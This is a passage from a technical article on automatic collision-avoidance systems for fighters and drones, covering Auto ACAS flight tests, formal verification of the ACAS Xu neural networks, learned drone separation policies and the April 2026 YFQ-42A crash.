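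### How much time an escape needs

Suppose two jets approach head-on at a closing speed of 600 metres per second, and one must move 150 metres out of the way. A 5 g pull from level flight gives a net upward acceleration of 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared, because gravity takes away one. The time needed is

√(2 × 150 / 39) ≈ 2.8 seconds,

during which the jets come 1.7 kilometres closer. If both jets move 75 metres in opposite directions, each needs

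√(2 × 75 / 39) ≈ 2.0 seconds,

or 1.2 kilometres. Cooperation therefore lets the system wait almost half a kilometre longer before it interferes.

These figures exclude the time needed to roll into the escape. At 60 degrees per second, the rate planned for piloted fighters in the flight tests, a quarter roll takes 1.5 seconds and uses another 900 metres. At 150 degrees per second, the rate in Saab's simulations, it takes 0.6 seconds and uses 360 metres.

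The simulated head-on case is a rough check. The jets closed at about 520 metres per second, so starting 1,050 metres apart left about two seconds before they would meet. One aircraft rolled through 110 degrees, which took at least 0.7 seconds. The remaining time was enough for the jets to miss each other by 69 metres, but not by 150.

### The flight tests of Auto ACAS

On 7 August 2003, two F-16s flew at each other repeatedly over California, and an automatic collision-avoidance system separated them every time without help from the pilots (U.S. Air Force, *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*). One of them was the jet that later became the X-62A. According to *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* (Swihart, Griffin and colleagues, 2003), the testers chose that jet partly because it could imitate an uncrewed aircraft. The project had begun with the question of how to fly several drones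 in the same airspace, with or without crewed aircraft.

The testers first used virtual targets, which a ground simulator sent over the same data link that a real aircraft would use. With two real jets, they began with large miss distances and planned to reduce them gradually.

Flight International's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports a total of 32 flights, 72 flight hours and 586 attempted collision runs, of which the team called 343 successful. The success rate was 59 percent with a virtual aircraft and 38 percent with two real ones. If every run belonged to one of these groups, the overall success rate implies that at most about 27 runs used two real aircraft.

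The test team concluded that the system always prevented a collision, even in failed runs, though often with about 100 feet to spare instead of the intended 200. But the pilots of the real aircraft always aimed to miss by at least 200 feet, so they should not have collided even without the system. The system sometimes handed back control while the jet was upside down or pointing 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the team recommended a safer, level hand-over.

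The tests in *Auto-ACAS* (Sundqvist, 2005) indicate that automatic collision avoidance works in principle, but that the margins and the hand-over still needed improvement. Sundqvist drew a broader conclusion, judging the concept proven and suitable for fighters and drones.

### Auto ICAS and the missing data link

An aircraft that dives away from its neighbour may hit the ground. To prevent this, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines air-to-air and ground collision avoidance. Avoiding the ground takes priority, and the system never starts an air-to-air escape that would require a second escape from terrain, as Lockheed Martin's programme manager explains in an Aviation Week report reposted on Grams Luftfartsblogg as *AW vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016). The air-to-air part calculates paths 4.5 seconds ahead.

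The Test Pilot School evaluated Auto ICAS in 2015, and longer flight tests followed at Edwards (Grams Luftfartsblogg, *ACAS for jagerfly veldig informativt*, 2017). AFRL considers the 2017 tests a success but says their data link was unsuitable for operational aircraft, which would need a fast, encrypted one. AFRL planned F-35 flight tests with the United Kingdom for the summer of 2022 and expected the same problem in those tests.

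The programme's manager also said in Aviation Week's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16* that "there is no official requirement for ICAS right now." In September 2024, an official description in DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) still said only that Auto ICAS had been developed, and mentioned no aircraft that carried it. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have announced since then that it has entered service.

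AFRL attributes about a quarter of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, an average of one aircraft a year. The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 F-16s and F-35s and eight pilots by 2040.

### When the other aircraft shares nothing

Auto ACAS had a mode that used sensors to avoid aircraft lacking the system, but the tests relied on the data link. Swihart and colleagues write that they chose the link for its availability and cost, not its performance. They warn that the link breaks down with large groups or swarms, because every aircraft must exchange data with every other.

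Without a shared escape path, the system cannot rely on the other aircraft to help or to announce its direction. In the example above, the time needed rises from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds if the other aircraft flies straight on. If it turns in the same direction as the escape at a net 3 g, the jets separate at only 1 g, and moving 150 metres apart takes about 5.5 seconds, or 3.3 kilometres. As with a safety filter, allowing for every possible turn would make the system intervene far too often.

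Jamming causes a similar problem for friendly aircraft. When messages stop arriving, Auto ACAS enlarges the space it reserves for the silent aircraft, since that aircraft may have turned. It also limits how quickly the escape direction can change near an activation, so that the last direction received is still roughly right. These measures are sensible for short interruptions, but during a long one the growing reserved spaces would either cause nuisance activations or overlap.

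If two aircraft are so close that their position uncertainties overlap, the system takes no action, because it cannot determine which is on the left and an escape might turn them into each other. Other equipped aircraft give the pair extra room. This rule prevents needless escapes in close formation. However, if jamming leaves two aircraft with only inertial navigation, each position may be 250 metres out after ten minutes at the drift rate given in the previous section, so the rule could disable the system at separations of up to about 500 metres.

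Spoofing is worse, because the computer may treat the false position as accurate and not enlarge the volume. Spoofing can also affect Auto GCAS, which AFRL describes as relying on satellite navigation and a terrain database. Given a false position, the system might pull the aircraft up when there is no hill ahead, or fail to pull up when there is.

The Auto GCAS recovery is predictable, like any fixed backup manoeuvre, and this predictability could help a pursuer at low altitude. If Auto ACAS reacted to enemy aircraft, an enemy could spoil a shot by flying straight at the attacker to trigger an avoidance manoeuvre. An enemy could also trigger one from a distance with forged messages, which is one reason encryption matters.

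### Whether a pilot in combat would switch it off

Pilots so far do not seem to switch off automatic ground collision avoidance in combat. In SOFREP's *Watch unconscious F-16 pilot saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system*, the commander of the test squadron credits the system with saving four pilots "in training and combat", so at least some pilots left it on in combat. The system sends out no signal and acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the early test team let pilots override it at all times because they insisted on final authority, but extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. The version in service does have an override.

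Leaving the automatic collision avoidance system on also has a risk. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool.

Auto ACAS would be harder to leave on because each aircraft must continuously broadcast its position and intended escape manoeuvre, and a stealthy aircraft may need to avoid transmitting. A pilot might also accept some risk of collision to keep a firing position. Lockheed Martin says the system is meant to prevent accidents in training exercises, where everyone can transmit. A force could use a directional, encrypted link or keep the system on only among its own drones.

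### A learned system for ground avoidance

*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues, April 2026) describes a learned agent that performs the recovery itself. Engineers at Turkish Aerospace trained the agent in simulation for the company's Hürjet jet trainer. Auto GCAS would protect an aircraft from a learned agent, whereas here the agent provides the protection.

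The agent receives the aircraft's motion, three measurements of the ground below and a 16 by 16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead. The distances resemble a laser scan but come from a stored map, so the system still depends on navigation. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, condenses the 256 distances, and the policy then commands the ailerons and elevator. With a single distance straight ahead, the agent could detect an obstacle but not a way round it. A 3 by 5 grid worked better, and the 16 by 16 grid worked best.

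The agent loses 250 points for a crash, as much as it can earn for a perfect flight. It also loses 250 for exceeding a negative load of 2 g. Those two penalties alone give the agent no incentive to choose an overload over a crash, although a pilot would usually survive the overload. The agent earns the reward for level flight only when no terrain lies within ten seconds ahead.

Ten seconds is long by the standards of Auto GCAS. In low flight through hills, terrain is often less than ten seconds away, and the team describes no separate trigger for deciding when the agent should take control from the pilot. The reward also includes no penalty for interfering with a pilot who is in no danger. It gives the highest priority to avoiding a crash, which the designers of Auto GCAS ranked below their other priorities.

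Sevgili and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that AI significantly improves ground avoidance. They cite favourable judgements from company experts and show graphs of a rescue, but report no crash rate over a set of test cases, no count of nuisance activations and no numerical comparison with a conventional system. The agent has not flown a real aircraft.

Auto GCAS pulls up even when flying through a gap between two peaks would be easier, so an agent that learned to use the gap could still have an advantage. Engineers could get some of the same benefit by adding fixed left and right escapes to a conventional system and letting the computer choose among them.

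A learned escape manoeuvre would be as hard to check as the agent it might have to override. Auto GCAS can predict its recovery because the recovery is always the same. To predict a learned escape, the computer would also have to simulate the network's choices, and small errors could lead to a different path. In an air-to-air version, each aircraft would transmit a path that its network might not follow once a nearby aircraft manoeuvred.

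One solution is to keep a conventional Auto GCAS as a backup, so that if a learned recovery fails, a checked one follows. The learned system would then have to act earlier than the conventional one, which leaves less room to avoid nuisance activations. The alternative is to check the network itself, as researchers have tried with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

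## Neural networks that give collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu)

Engineers can check a neural network mathematically if it is small enough. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn away from other aircraft, used 45 small networks that are among the most studied examples. Researchers have proved that these networks give sensible advice in many situations. They have also found encounters in which a drone follows the advice perfectly and still comes within 500 feet (152 metres) of an aircraft flying straight.

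The networks are research software, and no certified aircraft appears to carry them. They are a useful test of how far a proof can rule out dangerous unexpected behaviour in a learned system. ACAS Xu gives advice to a remote pilot, whereas the fighter systems in the previous section fly the escape manoeuvre themselves.

### From written rules to a table of advice

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, the successor to TCAS, the warning system in airliners. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It assumes that both aircraft will fly straight on and, if they would pass too close, calculates whether a climb or a descent would leave more room. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about an eighth when one of the two aircraft carries it. But TCAS also gives many needless warnings in busy airspace,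 and changing one rule can have effects that its designers find hard to predict.

The designers of ACAS X instead describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results are partly random. They list the possible states of the encounter and the possible pieces of advice. They also set the probability that one state follows another, and a reward that is very low for a near collision and slightly negative for a warning. A computer then calculates a score Q for each piece of advice a in each state s:

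Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T the probability that the next state will be s′, and γ the discount factor from the first section. The last term is the score of the best advice in that next state. All scores start at zero, and the computer recalculates them until they settle.

In an invented example, the system loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 2 points for giving a warning. Without a warning, the chance of a near collision is 1 percent, so the expected score is −10. If a warning reduces that chance to 0.1 percent, the expected score is −2 − 1 = −3, so the system should warn.

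The computer does all this on the ground. It needs no trial and error because the designers supply the probabilities. In flight, the system looks up the scores rather than recalculating them. Sensors are imprecise, so ACAS Xu considers several possible states of the other aircraft, weights each by its probability and picks the advice with the best average score.

ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents. ACAS Xu also advises turns, because many drones climb and descend more slowly. It was flight-tested on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014.

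### Forty-five networks in place of one table

The full table of turning advice for ACAS Xu was hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it to a little over 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers need something smaller than about 120 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table's scores.

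The network has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

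A later version replaced the single network with 45 to save computing time in flight. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. It processes the other five inputs through six layers with 300 units in total. In this version, the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

A network trained to copy a table is easier to check than an agent trained to dogfight, because the table holds a correct answer for each of its 120 million states. With a standard error formula, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turning advice. The scores for the best and second-best advice are often close, so a small error can swap their order. Julian and colleagues raised the share to between 90 and 94 percent with a formula that penalises such swaps more heavily. In simulated encounters, their compressed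 version did better than the original table on most measures, which they attribute to the network smoothing out jumps between entries.

Even the strong turn is gentle by fighter standards. At 200 metres per second, it takes about 1 g of sideways acceleration, and reversing course takes a minute. The system therefore has to act early, and the prototype becomes active when the other aircraft is about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away.

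### What a proof establishes

A simulation tests one encounter at a time, whereas formal verification can establish that a statement holds for every input within a range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a program that does this, and used it to check ten properties of the 45 networks. Under their third property, an intruder close ahead and approaching must never yield "clear of conflict". In symbols, if

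1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then

y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

The distance ρ is in feet and the speeds v are in feet per second. The angle θ places the intruder within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and ψ means it is flying almost exactly towards the drone. The y values are the scores for "clear of conflict" and the four turns. The network advises the option with the lowest score, so the last line means that at least one turn scores lower than "clear of conflict".

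Each of the 300 units in a network calculates max(0, x), so it either passes on its input or outputs zero. If engineers knew which of the two each unit was doing, they could treat the network as a set of linear equations and solve it easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within the range for which the network advises "clear of conflict". It solves the linear equations while letting some units temporarily break the max rule, then repairs those units. It splits the problem only when repeated repairs of a unit fail, creating one case where the unit outputs zero and another where it passes its input through unchanged. If no case contains a counterexample, the property holds throughout the range. Checking the third property on 42 networks took about eight hours, and the longest chain of splits averaged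 22 across the networks.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues ran 171 checks, each of one property on one network. They proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
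| 3. An intruder close ahead and approaching never yields "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Nor does a slower one close ahead and flying the same way | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. One network each gives the expected advice for a particular near or distant intruder | 4 | 0 | 0 |

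A refuted property is not always a danger. The team accepted the 35 failures of the second property because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. In the failure of the eighth property, the network really did depart from the table. Engineers had also seen this departure in simulation and planned to correct it by retraining. The proofs also have a small weakness, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and the team does not guarantee that rounding never affects a result.

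### Correct answers and unsafe flights

The third property covers encounters in which the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are 1,800 feet apart, they meet within 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 7 metres in that time, so it cannot prevent a near collision if both aircraft are at the same altitude. The network's answer is correct, but to prevent the near collision it would have had to advise a turn much earlier, which the property does not require.

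Advice that is reasonable at each step can also produce an unsafe flight path. If a network alternates each second between "strong left" and "strong right", the drone flies almost straight on, even though the network never wrongly reports that the way is clear. Closed-loop verification accounts for this by modelling the motion of both aircraft and all the advice that follows.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two simplified systems of their own, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They modelled these on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, which were not public. Their method divides all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every advisory the network could give there, and a second calculation finds every cell the aircraft could reach one second later.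 If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, then no near collision can ever happen under the assumptions.

For HorizontalCAS this took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and it proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof assumes that the drone flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185, that the intruder flies straight, and that the drone knows its position perfectly. The proof failed when the assumed turn rates were relaxed slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to warn more often, and could still prove safety when both aircraft departed from the assumed turn rates by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

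VerticalCAS was provably safe against an intruder that stays level, even when the pilot's acceleration differed somewhat from the advice. The proof failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the previous instruction. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a hand-written rule that forbids a second reversal, which corrects the learned system as a safety filter would.

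The safety proof for HorizontalCAS did not extend to position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance, which are easy to imagine in war. With such errors in many cells, the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and could alternate between them until the aircraft met. This does not show that a collision would happen, because the proof method also counts some paths that the real aircraft could not fly.

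### Near collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the original 45 networks over their full speed range, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They otherwise assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately.

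They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards. For each, they asked where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and whether the network would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of earlier positions or reached one outside the system's range, where an encounter begins. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. Whenever the rounded version led to a near collision, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

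The first near collisions turned up within a minute, and the original networks produced them too. In one encounter, the drone starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but is too slow to get clear. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind, and the network turns the drone back into its path when the drone was already moving out of it. Without the advice there would have been no near collision. In a third, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the aircraft meet, just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction, but the change is a large jump in the network's input. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the near collision.

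Ordinary testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the vertical gap closing, it took about 14 batches to find a single near collision. In the same-altitude near collisions, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. The backward search found near collisions in which the drone flew at 964 feet per second, far faster than in any the simulations found. The near-collision rates do not apply to real traffic, because every speed and direction was equally likely in the simulations.

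Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, which is easier to check because it behaves like a large table, but not to the original networks.

None of this shows that the accepted ACAS X systems are unsafe. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that international standards bodies accepted ACAS X after extensive validation, and that its logic comes from dynamic programming, the calculation that fills the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, also distinguishes ACAS Xa and Xu from the networks that imitate them, and calls those networks proof-of-concept implementations. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so the original table might avoid the encounters they found, or it might share some of them.

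### Faster checks of the same properties

Verification programs still compete on the prototype ACAS Xu networks in a yearly contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The contest includes 186 checks of these networks and allows each program 116 seconds per check, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The properties are the same ten as in 2017, so proving them faster gives no new evidence about whether a whole flight is safe.

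Another line of work estimates the probability that a network violates a specified property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that calculates upper and lower limits for this probability when the inputs vary at random. On the ACAS Xu networks, these limits were mostly closer together than those from an earlier program. Such an estimate is useful if the inputs vary because of sensor noise, but much less useful if an opponent chooses them.

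### Two fleets that learned to keep apart

The proofs above involve one drone with a network and one aircraft without one. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas, ten from each of two companies. Each company trained its own policy by reinforcement learning and kept it private. The routes merge at two points and cross at a third, so the drones must make room for each other.

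Each agent controls only its speed, and every three seconds it slows down, speeds up or keeps its speed. It receives the position, speed and heading of nearby drones ahead of it, on the assumption that they all broadcast this information honestly. One company's drones are faster and can detect others from 1,000 metres away, while the other company's drones can detect them from 750 metres. An agent loses one point for coming within 100 metres of another drone, which counts as a near collision, and the simulator then removes both drones. It loses up to a tenth of a point when the distance is between 100 and 500 metres.

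After 2,500 training runs, Sharifi and colleagues tested the policies in 300 further runs of about 12 minutes each:

| Policies of the two companies | Near collisions per run |
|---|---|
| Both random | 7.99 |
| Both hand-written rules | 0.77 |
| Both learned | 0.22 |
| Learned for the faster drones, hand-written for the slower | 0.006 |

The paper gives no near-collision figure for the learned policies before training. The random policies are a rough substitute, since an untrained agent also acts more or less at random. By that comparison, training removed about 97 percent of the near collisions, but one still occurred in roughly every four or five runs.

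About three-quarters of the remaining near collisions involved one drone from each company, compared with only about 15 percent under random policies. Training was therefore better at separating drones that shared a policy than drones with different policies. The routes may explain part of the difference, because drones from one company mostly follow each other along a route, while those from different companies have to merge.

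Sharifi and colleagues suspect that in dense traffic one agent's manoeuvre confuses or delays another, which is the mutual reaction listed in the first section as a source of surprise. They did not test this explanation, but could do so by replaying the runs with one drone's manoeuvre removed. The paper is also unclear about where the near collisions happened, since most are at the merging points according to the text, but all are at the crossing according to the table of results.

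The mixed pairing did far better than two learned policies, probably because the hand-written rules stayed the same throughout training, so the learning agent could adapt to them. The advantage was smaller when both companies flew the faster drones, with 0.14 near collisions per run for the mixed pairing against 0.30 for two learned policies. Even so, an air force flying learned agents from several suppliers together might be safer if some of its aircraft followed fixed, published rules. The two learned policies also had the benefit of training in the same airspace, whereas drones from two allied air forces might meet for the first time on a mission.

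### What a hostile aircraft does to the proofs

The closed-loop proofs depend on accurate tracking. ACAS X can track other aircraft through transponder replies and through broadcasts of their satellite-derived positions. Before relying on an aircraft's broadcasts, it validates them with a transponder reply, whose travel time shows how far away the aircraft is. It does not check every broadcast, so it might accept a false one between checks. A hostile aircraft can also switch its transponder off. ACAS X can use radar and cameras as well, if the drone carries them and they detect the intruder.

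Jamming can also make friendly aircraft hard to track. The HorizontalCAS proof failed when the error was 5 percent of the distance. At five kilometres, that is 250 metres, about the same as the ten-minute inertial drift in the earlier examples. At shorter distances, the same drift is a larger percentage of the distance.

The proofs also hold only if the intruder stays within modelled limits. The most permissive proof for HorizontalCAS allows it to turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second. A fighter flying at 200 metres per second with 3 g of sideways acceleration turns at about 8.4 degrees per second, more than 40 times as fast. Julian and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the drone, because such an intruder could chase the drone down. A better network would not change this, since a faster and more agile pursuer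 can force a collision whatever the advice is.

The method used to make the table is also unsuited to an opponent, because the formula for Q averages over the intruder's possible movements as if they were random. In HorizontalCAS, for example, the intruder has a 50 percent chance of flying straight and a 25 percent chance of turning gently to each side. A hostile pilot would choose whichever movement is worst for the drone. Planning for the worst case instead would cause too many warnings, as with Auto ACAS. An opponent who obtained a copy of the networks could also run Bak and Tran's backward search and fly one of the approaches it finds, in which case the odds of one in 88,000 would offer no protection.

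Both closed-loop studies of turning advice also assume that the drone flies straight or almost straight whenever the network outputs "clear of conflict". A learned agent flying the drone in a dogfight would be turning hard at that moment, so a proof would have to include the agent's policy. The HorizontalCAS networks have three inputs each, and covering them took 74 million cells. The policy of the small interceptor in the first section has 114 inputs. Dividing each of those into only two ranges would produce 2¹¹⁴ cells, or about 2 × 10³⁴.

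## The crash of the YFQ-42A drone in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Its manufacturer blamed an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. The crash injured nobody, and no published account suggests that a learned agent caused it. It is still relevant to mid-air collisions because a proof about a neural network is of little use if other software on the same aircraft fails, and the systems meant to prevent collisions may rely on the same weight and balance figures as the autopilot.

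### Uncrewed jets beside crewed fighters

The YFQ-42A belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the programme's uncrewed jets will fly beside crewed fighters such as the F-35, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take risks that pilots would otherwise face. The Air Force chose two designs in 2024. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October.

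The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from their mission autonomy, the software that decides what an uncrewed aircraft does. 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) quotes the service as calling this the decoupling of hardware and software. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, lets engineers move mission software from one type of aircraft to another. Flight-control software moves the control surfaces to carry out the mission software's decisions and keep the aircraft stable.

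Neither the Air Force nor the manufacturers appear to have said that any function of the two prototypes is learned. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the programme aims to use machine learning, and quotes General Atomics' president, David Alexander, describing a goal of "dogfighting at the speed of computers, not at the speed of pilots" rather than the software now on board.

The suppliers of mission autonomy describe what their software can do but not how they made it. Shield AI's Hivemind is supposed to steer around moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with crewed aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) quotes the company contrasting Hivemind with autopilots that only follow planned routes. A hand-written program can also change its route, so the contrast does not show whether Hivemind is a learned agent. Shield AI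 supplied a learned agent for the X-62A, but it may not have used the same methods here.

The YFQ-44A's first flight needed no learned decisions. Army Recognition reports that the aircraft followed a planned profile and worked its own controls and throttle under human supervision. The autopilot that failed on the YFQ-42A was probably conventional too, since engineers normally calculate weight and balance with written formulas, but General Atomics has not described it in enough detail to confirm this.

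### What General Atomics disclosed

The aircraft took off from a company-owned airport in the desert and crashed at about 1 p.m. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". He did not name the safeguards. He may have meant a system for ending the flight, or just the practice of flying over areas with few people.

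General Atomics reported on 21 May in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the aircraft was a total loss and that a safety review had traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software and reviewed the accident with the Air Force. Flights resumed 45 days after the crash, once technical authorities had endorsed the change.

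Alexander later said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. General Atomics' drones have logged more than nine million flight hours, but experience with older autopilots is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

The company's wording could mean either that the autopilot calculated the wrong weight and balance, or that it had the right values and calculated the wrong commands from them. General Atomics also did not disclose the size of the error, how the aircraft moved before it hit the ground, or whether the mission autonomy was on.

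The Air Force does not appear to have published its own finding on the YFQ-42A crash. On 30 October it released a report on a crewed T-38 trainer that had crashed on 12 May, five weeks after the YFQ-42A. AVweb's *Missed Maintenance Check Cited in T-38 Accident* reports that investigators traced that crash to a loose part and a missed inspection that should have found it. The Air Force may treat a prototype flown from a company's own airport differently from a trainer in service. Outsiders therefore depend on the account of the YFQ-42A's manufacturer, which was competing for a production contract at the time. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force officer in charge of buying fighters, presented the incident as a sign that the service had become more willing to accept risk (Defense One, 2026).

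### How a wrong weight misleads an autopilot

In steady level flight, the lift from the wings must equal the aircraft's weight:

½ρV²SC = mg

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The lift coefficient C grows as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, until the wing stalls and lift drops. The lowest speed at which the aircraft can stay up is therefore

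V_min = √(2mg / ρSC_max),

which rises with the square root of the mass.

Suppose an autopilot assumes a mass of 4,000 kilograms and calculates a minimum speed of 70 metres per second. It adds a 10 percent margin and climbs away at 77. If the aircraft really has a mass of 5,000 kilograms, its minimum speed is

70 × √(5,000 / 4,000) ≈ 78 metres per second,

so the margin has disappeared and the aircraft cannot hold its height. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.)

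An autopilot can often correct a smaller error without information about its cause. If the aircraft climbs less steeply than expected, the autopilot raises the nose to increase lift. Near the stall, raising the nose makes the error worse, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

A wrong centre of gravity affects how the aircraft pitches. When a gust pushes the nose up, the extra lift ΔL acts at a place called the neutral point. If the centre of gravity lies a distance d ahead of it, the gust also produces a turning force, or pitching moment:

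M = −ΔL × d

The minus sign means that the moment pushes the nose back down. With 5,000 newtons of extra lift and a distance of 0.2 metres, the autopilot can rely on a nose-down moment of 1,000 newton-metres. If the centre of gravity is actually 0.1 metres behind the neutral point, the same lift produces a nose-up moment of 500 newton-metres. This raises the nose further, which increases both the lift and the moment.

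Many fighters are unstable in this way by design, and their computers correct them many times a second. Engineers choose the strength of those corrections for a particular balance, so an autopilot set up for a stable aircraft may correct an unstable one too weakly. If it is set up for controls that have less effect than the real ones, it may correct too strongly and make the nose swing up and down. General Atomics has not said whether either happened on 6 April.

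A combat drone's weight and balance also change during flight as it burns fuel and releases weapons. The YFQ-44A carried inert air-to-air missiles in tests earlier in 2026, then fired one over the Mojave Desert in July (U.S. Air Force's *Planes over water* (2026)).

### When the protection has the same wrong figure

A weight error like the one in this crash could also affect run-time assurance, which has to predict how the aircraft will fly its escape manoeuvre. If the system takes an incorrect weight from the autopilot, its prediction will be wrong. However, the crash provides no evidence of how often learned agents choose dangerous manoeuvres, and no one has reported that a collision-avoidance system failed in it.

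In the previous example of two jets meeting head-on, one jet pulled 5 g and moved 150 metres out of the way in 2.8 seconds. Suppose the computer again assumes that the jet's mass is 4,000 kilograms when it is 5,000, and the wing is producing all the lift it can. The jet then pulls only 4 g. After subtracting 1 g for gravity, its upward acceleration is 3 g instead of 4, so it has moved about 112 metres when the two aircraft pass.

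That is still a miss, but the separation is a quarter less than planned, even without errors in position or timing. A wrong value for the centre of gravity could be worse, since the aircraft might lose control during the escape. In a system such as Auto ACAS, the error would also affect the other aircraft, because its computer would choose an escape based on a path that the heavier jet could not fly.

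Running the same calculation on a second computer would not help if both computers received the same wrong weight. A better check would use a separate measurement, such as acceleration along the runway. Ignoring drag and friction, 20,000 newtons of thrust would accelerate a 4,000-kilogram aircraft at 5 metres per second squared and a 5,000-kilogram aircraft at 4. A monitor could detect the difference before takeoff. This check would not detect a misplaced centre of gravity, which the monitor would have to infer from how the nose responds to the controls. General Atomics has not said whether its software change included such a check.

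Human takeover can fail for the same reason, because an operator on the ground who orders a turn may still need the faulty autopilot to carry it out. Keeping other aircraft out of the area does not depend on the drone's weight, so separation by procedure still works when the autopilot is wrong, provided that the drone comes down inside its own block of airspace.

### From test ranges to exercises

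Crewed aircraft have flown near the CCA prototypes since the beginning. Photographs in TWZ's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown (Updated)* show two L-29 jets accompanying the YFQ-44A on its first flight. Chase pilots are there to watch the test aircraft and can choose their distance from it, while a fighter pilot on a mission has other things to watch.

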